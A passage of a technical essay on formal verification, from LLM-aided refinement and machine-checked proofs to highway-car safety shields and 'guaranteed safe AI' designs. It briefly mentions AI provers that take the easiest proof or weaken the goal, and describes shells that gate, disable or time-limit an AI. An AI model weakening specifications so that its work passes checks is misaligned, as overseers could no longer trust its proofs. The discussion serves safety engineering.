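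In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhu, Magill and colleagues search for a short program and its safety proof together. If the user allows programs of the form v = a·p, the search might first try a = −3. This takes the car from p = 1 to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the verifier returns p = 1 as a counterexample, which rules out every a that fails there. The search then tries a = −1, which takes the car from p to p/2. This preserves the invariant p > 0, so the car is safe for any number of cycles. Zhu and colleagues report low overhead on a wide range of control problems, but the method can only find programs of the form the user allowed.

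### Refinement steps from a language model

The newer route starts from the specification and needs no trained policy. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, present LLM4PR, which combines a version of GPT-4 with the proof assistant Coq. The user writes the first specification by hand in the form x : [P, Q], which means "change only x, and if P holds at the start, make Q hold at the end". The language model then picks a refinement law. The main ones are VDM's decomposition rules in another notation:

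```
assignment  x : [P, Q]  ⊑  x = E,  if P implies Q with E in place of x
sequence    x : [P, Q]  ⊑  x : [P, M] ; x : [M, Q]
choice      x : [P, Q]  ⊑  if G then x : [P ∧ G, Q]
                           else x : [P ∧ ¬G, Q]
loop        x : [P, I ∧ ¬G]  ⊑  x : [P, I] ;
                while G do x : [I ∧ G, I ∧ progress]
```

The model chooses the law and fills in the blanks, such as the expression E. LLM4PR works out the conditions that make the step valid and passes them to automatic provers. If the provers succeed, the tool saves the code and moves on to the remaining specifications. If they fail, the model gets the error message and tries again. After several failures, the tool goes back a step and has the model choose a different law.

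Cai and colleagues use square roots as an example because GPT-4 and the coding assistant Copilot both got them slightly wrong when they wrote the program in one go. Both programs searched for the square root of N between 0 and N, which misses the root when N is between 0 and 1. For example, the square root of 0.25 is 0.5.

Under LLM4PR's laws, a development could go as follows. The program must find two numbers x and y that enclose the root and lie at most e apart. Let I be the condition 0 ≤ x < y ∧ x² ≤ N < y². The specification is then

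x, y : [N ≥ 0 ∧ e > 0, I ∧ y − x ≤ e]

| Law | Model's proposal | What the prover has to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Repeat while y − x > e, keeping I true | The loop ends with I and y − x ≤ e | Accepted, two parts remain |
| Assignment | x = 0, y = N | 0 < N and N < N² | Rejected, false for N = 0.25 |
| Assignment | x = 0, y = N + 1 | 0 < N + 1 and N < (N + 1)² | Accepted |
| Choice, then assignment | m = (x + y)/2; if m² ≤ N then x = m, else y = m | Both branches keep I true and halve y − x | Accepted |

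The prover catches GPT-4's mistake at the line that contains it, before the model writes the loop body. Tests would catch the mistake only if they included a number below 1.

A whole number that falls on every pass of a loop must eventually reach zero, but a fraction can keep shrinking without ever reaching its target. LLM4PR therefore requires a limit on the number of passes or adds a check that the quantity changed. The check matters because processors round numbers. One of GPT-4's repaired programs ran forever on the square root of 5 because rounding kept returning the same value. With the check, the program stops with an error, so a controller would still need a fallback.

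Refine4LLM, a successor to LLM4PR presented by Cai, Hou and colleagues in *Automated program refinement* (2025), also learns new refinement laws. It produced more robust code than the best earlier tools and took less time to refine and verify it. LLM4PR's laws keep the same data representation throughout, so a VDM team would have to do data reification separately.

### Machine-written proofs in 2026

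Jones allowed a designer to go from specification to program in one step, though this required a difficult proof. Language models have made such proofs so much easier to produce that many newer systems take this single step.

Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) illustrates how much work verification used to take with CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Its solution was a language model that adds the hints Dafny's verifier needs. For Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a success rate of 91 per cent on single functions.

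In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three AI agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems for the proof assistant Lean. For each problem, an agent has to write a formal specification from an English description, prove it equivalent to a human-written reference, write the program and prove that the program meets the reference. In 2025 the best systems had completed all four steps for one problem. The best agent in this study completed them for 59, and faults in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. On problems with sound premises, the agents succeeded in 75.2 to 96.2 per cent of cases.

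Those programs are only a few lines long. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work on real software, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each proof concerns a fuzz test, a small program that feeds arbitrary data into a library to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. The proofs assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a formal model of Linux and of the RISC-V processor. They don't cover other ways of calling the libraries.

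The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Nobody will read the proofs, but the proof assistant's kernel checked them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

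Running without errors is a weak property for a controller, because a program that returns −5 at every position can run without errors and still make the car crash. Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, by showing that it conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950.

VDM lacks a verified route to machine code, and proofs about compiled code could provide one. A team could write or generate C from its model, compile it with any compiler and prove that the machine code meets the specification, whereas VeriPhy's proof depends on a single verified compiler. In October 2026, Leip announced in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that AI models and human experts had together produced a machine-checked proof covering a whole Linux process on x86, the usual processor family in desktop computers and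 servers.

A proof never covers everything a program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib with random inputs and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses.

### Checking the specification

A specification that lacks one condition can admit a wrong program. If somebody leaves x < y out of the square-root specification, the program `x = 0; y = -N - 1` meets it, because 0 ≤ N, (N + 1)² > N, and y − x is negative and therefore below e. The proof that the program meets the specification succeeds, even though the program finds no root. Similarly, an AI that was given SAFE and looked for the easiest proof would probably start with `return 0`.

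An impossible precondition is harder to notice. Suppose an AI drafts a controller's specification and, to be cautious, requires that every velocity be safe before anyone calls it:

```
pre  forall u : real & p + T * u > 0
```

No position satisfies this precondition, because u = −p/T always violates it. VDM's satisfiability obligation doesn't catch the mistake, since it requires a result only when the precondition holds. For the same reason, the domain and result rules hold for any program, including one that always returns −5. Engineers would find the mistake if they had to show that at least one position meets the precondition, or if they tried to write a test.

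AI tools make mistakes of this kind. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a tool that had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number, and because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5 per cent of an agent's graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning.

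An AI-written model of existing code can also misrepresent that code. One such model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, stored received votes in a set and so kept outdated ones. The real program uses a map, in which a new vote replaces the old one. A VDM team would look for such a difference when checking the retrieve function, but Tolmach and Klaus say that automatic formalization tends to skip the step that links model and code.

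People make these mistakes too. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Some pairs of specifications passed the equivalence test only because no program could meet either of them. An earlier study that tested the specifications automatically had flagged 18, so AI agents seem to be useful reviewers, but they aren't reliable enough to work alone. In research on Verus that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

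Some disagreements have no right answer until a user chooses one. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 problem descriptions, and only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched the references. The descriptions often left open what should happen in unusual cases, so the other specifications weren't necessarily wrong. An engineer has to make those choices for a controller, and a list of alternatives from an AI would at least show which choices are open.

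Teams can stop an AI from weakening the goal by keeping the goal where the AI can't change it. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes storing theorem statements in a separate directory and using two tools to check that each finished proof proves exactly those statements. Refinement gives similar protection below the top level, because the domain and result rules reject any step that weakens the specification. But these rules can't protect the top-level specification, because there is no higher specification to check it against. Anthropic reduced this problem by taking its specifications from fuzz tests that developers already used.

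A program can only be checked against rules that someone has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break implicit rules and rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. Each rule found this way could become an invariant in the next version of the specification.

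The VDM practice of running a model before proving anything about it suits machine-written specifications well, but there seems to be no published system in which a language model writes VDM. In the closest study, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues used a language model to draft and refine models of a planetary rover in ASMETA, another executable modelling language, with a person reviewing the work as it progressed. Speakers at a workshop of Overture, the open-source project around VDM, have presented translations from VDM to Isabelle/HOL, which would give a language model a checker to work against. Even a correct specification may need rewriting before anyone tries to prove things about it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that an AI-written model can be correct but very hard to prove anything about, for example because it processes a list from the inconvenient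 end.

### Perception and AI-written shells

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that systems that learn readable policies for video games usually start with a neural network that finds the objects in each image. The readable program receives only the list of objects. In a car, that network would be the pedestrian detector, which nobody can specify. An AI could write the detector as source code, but code that needed millions of fitted numbers to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post would still be a neural network.

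So this approach can replace networks that compute a command from a few measurements, but not perception networks. A car that uses a camera still needs a shell, which AI can also write. A language model could write the sensor and motor drivers that VeriPhy leaves unverified, along with the timer and the conversion to machine arithmetic, and prove that they meet a specification.

Proofs like those for the 123 libraries would also help with Any ⊑ N. If a proof ruled out memory errors in the library that runs the network, engineers could rely less on the barrier between network and shell. But Anthropic's proofs assume a single thread, and libraries that run large networks normally use many threads and often a graphics processor.

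The fallback controller may benefit most, because it limits how much progress a shell can guarantee. If AI can write a controller that follows a lane at moderate speed, given reliable measurements of the lane and the car ahead, and prove it correct, engineers can use it instead of one that only brakes. The car would then keep moving safely even if the network proposed −5 every time.

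## Whether the model behind the proof matches the simulator, the sensors and the road

A fallback controller that can follow a lane keeps a car safe only if the brakes, the sensors and the other traffic behave as its proof assumes. The safety proofs for shells and verified networks likewise rest on a world model, the mathematical description of the controlled system and its surroundings, and cannot show that this model is correct. Nearly all of them also assume that the controller receives correct observations.

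Researchers have measured the mismatch in a setting where it should be small because the environment was itself a computer program.

### One highway, described twice

The 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods set a shared problem in which a neural network drives a car along a highway and a safety controller has to prevent collisions. The organisers supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and several trained networks. The specification and the simulator's code therefore gave separate descriptions of the same highway.

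Prebet and colleagues, whose paper also contains the toy car, built their world model from the document. Two cars share one lane, and neither reverses or exceeds a top speed V. The network's car is behind and reacts at least every T seconds, while the car in front may change its acceleration at any moment. Let d be the gap between their bumpers, v the speed of the network's car and v_f the speed of the car in front. Let B be the hardest any car can brake, and b the braking rate that the network's car can always achieve. If the network's car won't come to a stop within the cycle, it may choose an acceleration a when

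d > v·T + a·T²/2 + (v + a·T)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The first two terms together give the distance the car covers before its next decision. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is how far the car in front travels if it brakes as hard as it can. Apart from notation, this is the safe-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving that the case study recommended.

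Suppose that both cars brake at 5 metres per second squared, a cycle lasts one second, and the following car travels at 30 metres per second behind a car travelling at 20. Braking at once requires a gap of 90 − 40 = 50 metres, holding the speed requires 30 + 90 − 40 = 80 metres, and accelerating at 5 metres per second squared requires 32.5 + 122.5 − 40 = 115 metres. At a gap of 90 metres, the following car may brake or hold its speed, but not accelerate. Below 50 metres, even immediate braking might not prevent a collision, so the proof excludes such starting states.

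Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car that starts in a permitted state and stays within this envelope never hits the car in front, however long it drives. They also proved the reverse case, in which the network's car is ahead and another car may catch up with it. Both proofs hold for any values of the constants that fit the specification.

### From one acceleration to three outputs

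The envelope chooses an acceleration, but the highway network returns three numbers, for braking, holding the speed and accelerating. The car takes the action with the largest number, or the slower action if there is a tie. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller with the same shape:

```
choose any numbers y1, y2, y3
if y1 is largest, brake at some rate between b and B
if y2 is largest, hold the speed
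if y3 is largest, accelerate
continue only if the car is braking or the envelope permits the action
```

They proved that the system with this controller refines the system with the original envelope. Their notation, α ≤ β, puts the more concrete program on the left and means that α can reach only states that β can also reach. With E for the system under the envelope and E₃ for the system with three outputs, the result in VDM's direction is

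E ⊑ E₃

The variables y1, y2 and y3 don't exist in E, so the formal statement lets E set them to arbitrary values first. A VDM engineer would get the same effect from a retrieve function that discards the three variables. KeYmaera X checked the refinement in about seven seconds, and the collision proof then carried over to E₃.

If the network picks an unsafe acceleration, the program's last line blocks the run, so the proof doesn't cover what happens next. A real car still has to do something. Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex to turn E₃ into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. They tried this condition in a monitor with braking as its fallback, in a shield, and as a query for a network verifier. In all three, braking passes without any further test.

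### A network that had never crashed

The first network had two layers of 256 neurons. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in the simulator's normal traffic and 1,000 in which the car in front made an emergency stop and the network's car could brake only at the rate b. Every run started in a state from which the envelope could keep the car safe. Prebet and colleagues give these results:

| | Network alone | Monitored | Shielded |
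|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic, average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Normal traffic, runs with a crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Braking car ahead, average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Braking car ahead, runs with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In normal traffic the monitor reduced the reward by about 5 per cent, while the shield did not reduce it. This is probably because the shielded car held its speed in 6.3 per cent of time steps and the monitored car never did. Both safeguards tripled the reward when there was a braking car ahead.

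Testing only in normal traffic would have given a team no reason to distrust this network. The verifier NCubeV checked it in 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of the input space where the network picks an action the envelope forbids. Such an action leads to a crash only if the traffic then behaves badly enough. The researchers started simulations from representative points in these regions and got 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which braking could have prevented, and 3,593 with a braking car ahead.

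The training explains much of this. Highway-env controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion, and these cars rarely brake hard. The simulator also gives the network's car full braking power every time, although the document allows for less. It seems to start journeys from only a small part of the permitted states.

For a second network, the researchers gave cars a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control cycle, and drew 80 per cent of the starting states from those the envelope can keep safe. They also simplified the task by assuming full braking power, and reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier. The network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car. This puts its crash rate below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, for starting states like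 those sampled.

The verifier still returned 11,059 unsafe regions after 1.9 hours, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking car. The two region counts don't show which network is safer, because regions differ in size and the second check covered up to five cars instead of two. Both networks had completed 1,000 simulations without a crash, but those simulations missed thousands of crashes for each network.

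The check with up to five cars also required the assumption that each car beyond the one in front is faster than the car behind it, so the car in front has nothing to run into. On a real road, a car that hits a stationary lorry stops within a few metres, much more abruptly than B allows.

### Where the simulator departed from the model

The worst mismatch was that the braking action, "slower", could make the car accelerate. In the configuration that the organisers had used for their networks, "slower" and "faster" changed a target speed in steps of 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. At 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "slower" reduced the target to 15, so the car still accelerated. This removes the basis of the guarantee, because the monitor accepts braking without a test and also uses it as the fallback. The researchers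 had to switch to a configuration that sets the acceleration directly and train new networks, so their verification results don't apply to the networks that came with the case study.

The replacement setting takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration. If a programmer supplies the list −5, 0, 5 instead, the simulator spreads the actions between −5 and 0. The car could then never speed up, and Python would not report an error.

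The simulator also occasionally produced speeds below 0 or above V. The proof's invariant excludes such states, and the shield was designed to switch off outside the invariant, which would have left the network in sole control. The researchers widened the limits in the check to keep the shield running. For speeds above V this looks harmless, because the theorem holds for any positive V and the distance rule for a car behind another doesn't contain V. But the proof doesn't cover a car that rolls backwards.

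The shield was supposed to compare each observed movement with the world model and act only when the movement was consistent with the model. In early experiments, the simulator differed so much from the model that this check would have disabled the shield in most states. The researchers therefore relaxed the check to test only whether the current state lies inside the invariant. The relaxed check can accept a movement that the model rules out, such as a car ahead braking harder than B. The shield stays on, but passing the check is no longer evidence that the safety theorem applies.

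Prebet and colleagues nevertheless write that the monitor and the shield provably avoid these crashes. That is true of the cars in their model, but the proof doesn't cover the highway-env simulator. The 4,000 protected runs without a crash are good experimental evidence for the simulator, and they suggest that the envelope leaves enough margin to cover the remaining differences between it and the model.

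The last mismatch was in how the simulator calculates motion. In 181 of the second network's crashes in normal traffic and 40 of those with a braking car, the car would have crashed even if it had braked at once, which the theorem rules out. The simulator advances time in small steps, using Euler's method. In its simplest form, this method treats the speed as constant during each step, so a braking car travels too far. A car that brakes from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, but the method gives 91.5 metres with ten steps per second and 90.15 with a hundred.

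With finer steps, the impossible crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained. The theorem therefore still holds, and the impossible crashes were false alarms. But the same method underestimates how far an accelerating car travels, so coarse steps can also hide a crash.

In each of these disagreements, the researchers assumed that the document was correct and the simulator was wrong, though they admit this assumption isn't always right. They conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. Gu (2024) argues more broadly in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* that reinforcement-learning platforms concentrate on algorithms and training performance and often neglect to check whether their models and reward functions are correct.

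### Other shields for the same highway

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues left the supplied networks unchanged and added an executable formal model that can override their actions. The model compares the gap with the RSS distance and replaces the network's action with "slower" if the gap is too small. Other rules make the car speed up when the road ahead is clear and move to the right lane when it is free.

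Without this enforcer, 210 of 400 runs ended in a crash, compared with 1 of 800 with it. The difference overstates the enforcer's benefit, because half the runs used networks that had been rewarded for crashing during training, and those networks crashed in all 200 of their runs without the enforcer. The ordinary networks crashed in 10 of their 200 runs without it, always on the three-lane highway.

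The most cautious rule kept the distance that would be safe at top speed behind a stationary car. Under this rule, the ordinary single-lane network covered 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres without the enforcer. The enforcer slowed the car until no other car was in view and then switched off, and the network then slowed to a halt. With the RSS rule and the rule for speeding up, the same network covered 1.44 kilometres without a crash. On average, the enforcer added at most about 6 seconds of computing time to a 100-second run, or roughly 30 milliseconds per decision.

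Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to verify that the enforcer follows its own rules, for example that it always outputs "slower" when the gap is below the RSS distance. They didn't prove that following the rules prevents collisions. Because they used the supplied networks, their "slower" was presumably the action that lowers a target speed, so the car may not brake at the rate the RSS formula assumes. The rule for moving right checks only for cars in front, although a faster car could be approaching from behind in the lane to the right.

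FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a shield that searches for dangers while the car drives. The network ranks its actions, and a model checker goes down the list until it finds one that can't violate the safety rule before the next check. The rule is that the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, must not fall below 2 seconds. The search is fast because it looks only as far ahead as the next check. FOMAAD reports that the shield effectively prevented collisions with little loss of efficiency, but gives no crash counts.

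A 2-second rule with such a short horizon can still let a car reach a state where it can't avoid a collision. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. After one second the gap is 12.5 metres and the closing speed is 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds and the search finds no violation. If the rear car now brakes equally hard, the gap keeps shrinking at 5 metres per second, and the cars collide 2.5 seconds later. The envelope of Prebet and colleagues would have required an initial gap of more than 30 metres.

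The group that set the case study has also built a shield. Vu used a B model with the RSS distance to restrict a highway network's actions and found that this improved safety. The shield in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces a fixed distance of 20 metres, permits no risk over an unlimited time, and took at most 50 seconds to compute. But the car's speed is limited to between 20 and 29 metres per second, so it can't avoid a stationary obstacle by braking. "No risk" must therefore depend on what the model allows other traffic to do.

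### A wrong distance that passes the test

In highway-env the controller reads the other cars' positions from the simulator's memory. On a road, a perception network would have to estimate them from camera images or other sensor data, and the shell would use those estimates.

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) shows where these estimates enter a proof. Its model gives the obstacle's position, x_c, an arbitrary value and continues only if that value leaves the car room to stop. The obstacle-detection software supplies x_c, and because the model allows nearly any value, the proof holds for every implementation of that software. But x_c stands for both the position the software reports and the obstacle's actual position, so the theorem guarantees only that the car stops before the reported position.

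*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) also puts perception in the assumed environment, and illustrates modelling errors that let a faulty controller be proved safe. Overly strong assumptions can do this, as the impossible precondition did in the last section.

An ordinary measurement error can cause a crash even when the shell is correct. Suppose the cars are travelling at the earlier speeds of 30 and 20 metres per second, and the perception network estimates the gap at 85 metres when it is really 70. Holding speed requires a gap of 80 metres, so the shell allows the car to do so. The car in front then brakes hard. One second later the gap is 57.5 metres, and even if the network measures this correctly and the shell brakes at once, the car hits the one in front at 10 metres per second. With a correct reading at the start, the shell would have braked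 a second earlier and stopped the car with 20 metres to spare.

If the engineers know that the network never overestimates the gap by more than e metres, they can repair the shell by subtracting e from every reading before the test. With e = 15, the reading of 85 counts as 70 and the shell brakes. However, a car with perfect readings must now keep 95 metres away when 80 would be enough.

Errors in speed need a margin too. If the car in front is travelling at 20 metres per second but the network estimates 22, the required gap falls from 80 to 71.6 metres. No margin helps when the network misses the car altogether, because the shell then has no distance to subtract the margin from.

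### Late and partial observations

Suppose the network takes half a second to process an image. The shell then receives car positions that are half a second old, and the car in front may have started braking since. If the network's car has kept its speed in the meantime, engineers can treat the delay as extra reaction time. At 30 m/s, the required gap grows by 0.5 × 30 = 15 metres, from 80 to 95.

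When the sensors show only part of the scene, the shell has to choose an action that is safe in every situation that would produce the same observation. The feedback refinement relations of Reissig and colleagues impose this requirement for grid cells, and the same requirement applies in fog. If the car can see 80 metres ahead, a stationary car may be just beyond that distance, so with a one-second delay before braking, the approaching car must drive at no more than about 23.7 metres per second to be able to stop in time.

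The enforcer's only crash came from a gap of this kind. The researchers had assumed that the enforcer wasn't needed when the observations included no other car in its car's lane. But the observations covered only the four nearest cars ahead, in any lane. In the run that crashed, the nearest car in the same lane was not among those four until the network's car overtook a vehicle in another lane. With one decision per second, it was then too late to avoid the crash.

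Doubling the decision rate removed the crash, but Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures may still be possible. If the four nearest cars are all in other lanes, any car missing from the observation is at least as far away as the fourth, so a shell could instead assume a stationary car at that distance. This is safe, but it would slow the car down a lot in dense traffic. The simulator's 200-metre range causes a similar problem, since a car travelling at 40 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 267 metres to stop.

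*An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes a method that verifies each planned trajectory while the car drives. The check accounts for uncertain measurements, disturbances and what other road users might do next. This removes the need to verify every traffic situation in advance, but someone still has to supply the limits on the measurement errors.

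### What would have to be measured

A statistical technique called conformal prediction can derive such a limit from test measurements, without any knowledge of how the network works. Suppose engineers compare the network's distances with those from an accurate laser scanner in 999 separate situations and sort the overestimates from smallest to largest. If the next situation comes from the same conditions as the tests, its overestimate has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the 990th on the list.

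A breach rate of 1 per cent is far too high for a shell, because at ten measurements a second it allows an average of 360 breaches an hour. A limit that fails at most once in a million measurements requires at least 999,999 test situations. Errors also tend to persist, because a network that fails to recognise an unusual lorry in one image will probably fail in the next. The failure rate isn't guaranteed for weather or vehicles that the tests didn't include.

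Checking the world model at runtime detects other failures. If the car in front slows by 8 metres per second in one second and the model permits only 5, the shell detects that an assumption is false, but this may happen too late. At a gap of 85 metres and the usual speeds, the shell would let the network's car hold its speed while the car in front braked. After that second, if the network's car could brake only at its guaranteed rate, it would need 10 metres more to stop than it has left. Engineers therefore have to measure how hard real cars brake before they choose B, and keep the runtime check to warn them if they chose badly.

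The runtime check can't replace the error limit either. If the network overestimates every distance by a constant 15 metres, the reported gap changes exactly as the real gap does, so the movement looks normal. Detecting the error requires an independent measurement, such as a second sensor or the kind of evidence that a railway network must provide under certified control.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) combines proof with testing for this reason. The proof covers every situation in a model of the physics, and the tests provide evidence that the model behaves as its designers expect. Its tools can also compile a model and search it for counterexamples when a proof fails. But tests in a simulator only compare one model with another. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) mentions recent work that validates autonomous driving on small-scale cars, where friction, sensor noise and delays are real, although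 these tests do not include motorway traffic.

For a full-size car, it would be useful to know the share of control cycles in which the complete model check passes and the largest perception errors in each kind of weather and traffic. If the check failed in most states, as it would have in highway-env, the proof would be largely irrelevant to that car. But if it failed only rarely, engineers could examine each failure and adjust B, b or T, because the collision theorem holds for any permitted values of these constants. The highway studies provide neither figure for a real car because they were all done in simulation.

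## Whether a shell can be specified for general-purpose AI

The shell for a highway car tests a gap and two speeds, and it can brake when the test fails. A general-purpose AI system writes text and code, runs other programs and deals with people, so its shell would have to judge an email, a script or a piece of advice. No short list of measurements determines whether an email is safe to send, and many tasks have no safe fallback like braking.

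In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless propose a family of designs for advanced AI that resembles a proved shell. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI counts as "guaranteed safe" only if the world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and the specification expresses the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

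Engineers need the world model because most safety requirements concern outcomes. Without it, they can specify which answers the system may give to a question, but not that nobody gets hurt when a reader acts on an answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | A specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary |
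| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The toy car has a level 3 specification and a level 10 proof. Its world model probably belongs at level 3, because people can audit the formula for its motion but nobody has derived it from fundamental physics. For general-purpose AI, the hard part is raising the levels of the world model and the specification. At level 4 of the specification scale, for example, the top layer of the specification is ordinary logic, but neural networks define words such as "person" or "injury", and someone would have to trust those networks.

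### A proof with every output

In these designs the AI cannot act on the world directly, because the verifier has to approve its outputs. One way to build this is to make the AI supply a proof with each action, much as the railway network supplied a certificate with each path:

```
(action, proof) := AI(observation)
if Check(proof, action, M, S) then do action
else do fallback
```

Here M is the world model and S is the safety specification. If Check accepts only valid proofs and the fallback always satisfies S, the shell satisfies S in M whatever the AI returns. This is the first line of the monotonicity argument, with a proof checker in place of the test p + T·u > 0. The checker can be small; Dalrymple and colleagues mention one of a few hundred lines. The shell runs the fallback whenever the AI can't find a proof, so this design has become much more practical as AI has learned to write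 proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to watch for observations that contradict M. If it finds any, it disables the AI and hands control to a trustworthy backup, like the fallback controller in a shell. Engineers can also approve the AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier because engineers have less of the future to model. A time limit works well for a machine that can come to rest, but the effects of an email sent by the AI continue after the period ends.

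### Which VDM steps have a counterpart

| VDM step | Counterpart in guaranteed safe AI | What is missing for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract state | World model | Engineers have to discover the model, because they didn't design the world |
| Postcondition | Safety specification | A formula for words such as "harm" |
| Satisfiability | Backup system | A safe action in every situation |
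| Validation | Expert audit and public deliberation | Agreed answers to test against |
| Data reification | Proof that the model is a sound abstraction of reality | A map from text and events to the model's state |
| Operation decomposition | Splitting the proof between components | Specifications for the AI components |
| Proof obligations | Proof certificates | Little in principle, although some proofs may be too hard to find |

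The row on data reification hides a difference in direction. Dalrymple and colleagues call a model a sound abstraction if

the real system's step, followed by abstraction ⪯ abstraction, followed by the model's step

In the version without probabilities, this means that the model must have a matching change for every change the real world can make. This is Jones's relational rule with the world in place of the code, written in refinement notation as M ⊑ World. When a VDM proof of this kind fails, the designer can rewrite the code. Here the engineers have to make M permit more, because they can't rewrite the world. Every possibility they add to M makes some actions harder to prove safe.

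People are the extreme case to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest that M should instead list a set of possible behaviours for each person, with the proof covering all of them. Suppose the AI is about to email a colleague. If M allows every possible response, some will be harmful, so the shell has to block every email. If M excludes the harmful responses, justifying the exclusion requires the psychological theory that the list was meant to make unnecessary.

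### Validation without agreed answers

Some of VDM's validation methods still apply. Engineers can run a world model on past events, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing whether learned models give enough weight to the models scientists have published. They also expect AI to help by proposing and criticising specifications and by finding cases where two candidates give different results.

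Someone still has to decide each of those cases. Sony's engineers could find the errors in their specification because people broadly agreed on what a train ticket should do. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people dispute whether anyone was harmed in borderline cases. Suppose a chatbot advises a user to leave a secure job and start a risky business. The team could run the specification to find out whether it forbids this advice, but they would still need to know whether it should.

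A team can replace "harm" with something it can measure, such as hospital admissions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a measure may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for it. This undermines validation by sampling, because an AI that searches for the best permitted action may settle on a rare case that the specification gets wrong and that ten thousand typical test cases would miss.

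The closest current work to VDM's validation is part of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann argues that as AI takes over the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit these carefully. ARIA funds research on tools to help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how to combine the views of everyone a specification affects, including their views on acceptable risk. VDM has no step for combining views because the customer decides.

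### "Never delete a file outside this folder"

Some rules for a general-purpose AI are as easy to specify as the toy car's. Suppose an AI agent works on a user's computer and must never delete a file outside one folder. A first specification treats the disk as a map from paths to contents:

```
files : map Path to Data

STEP (a : Action)
  pre   true
  post  ∀p ∈ dom files · ¬inside(p) ⇒ p ∈ dom files′
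```

A path is a sequence of names, dom files is the set of paths where a file exists, and inside(p) means that p begins with the folder's path. Every file outside the folder before the step must still exist after it.

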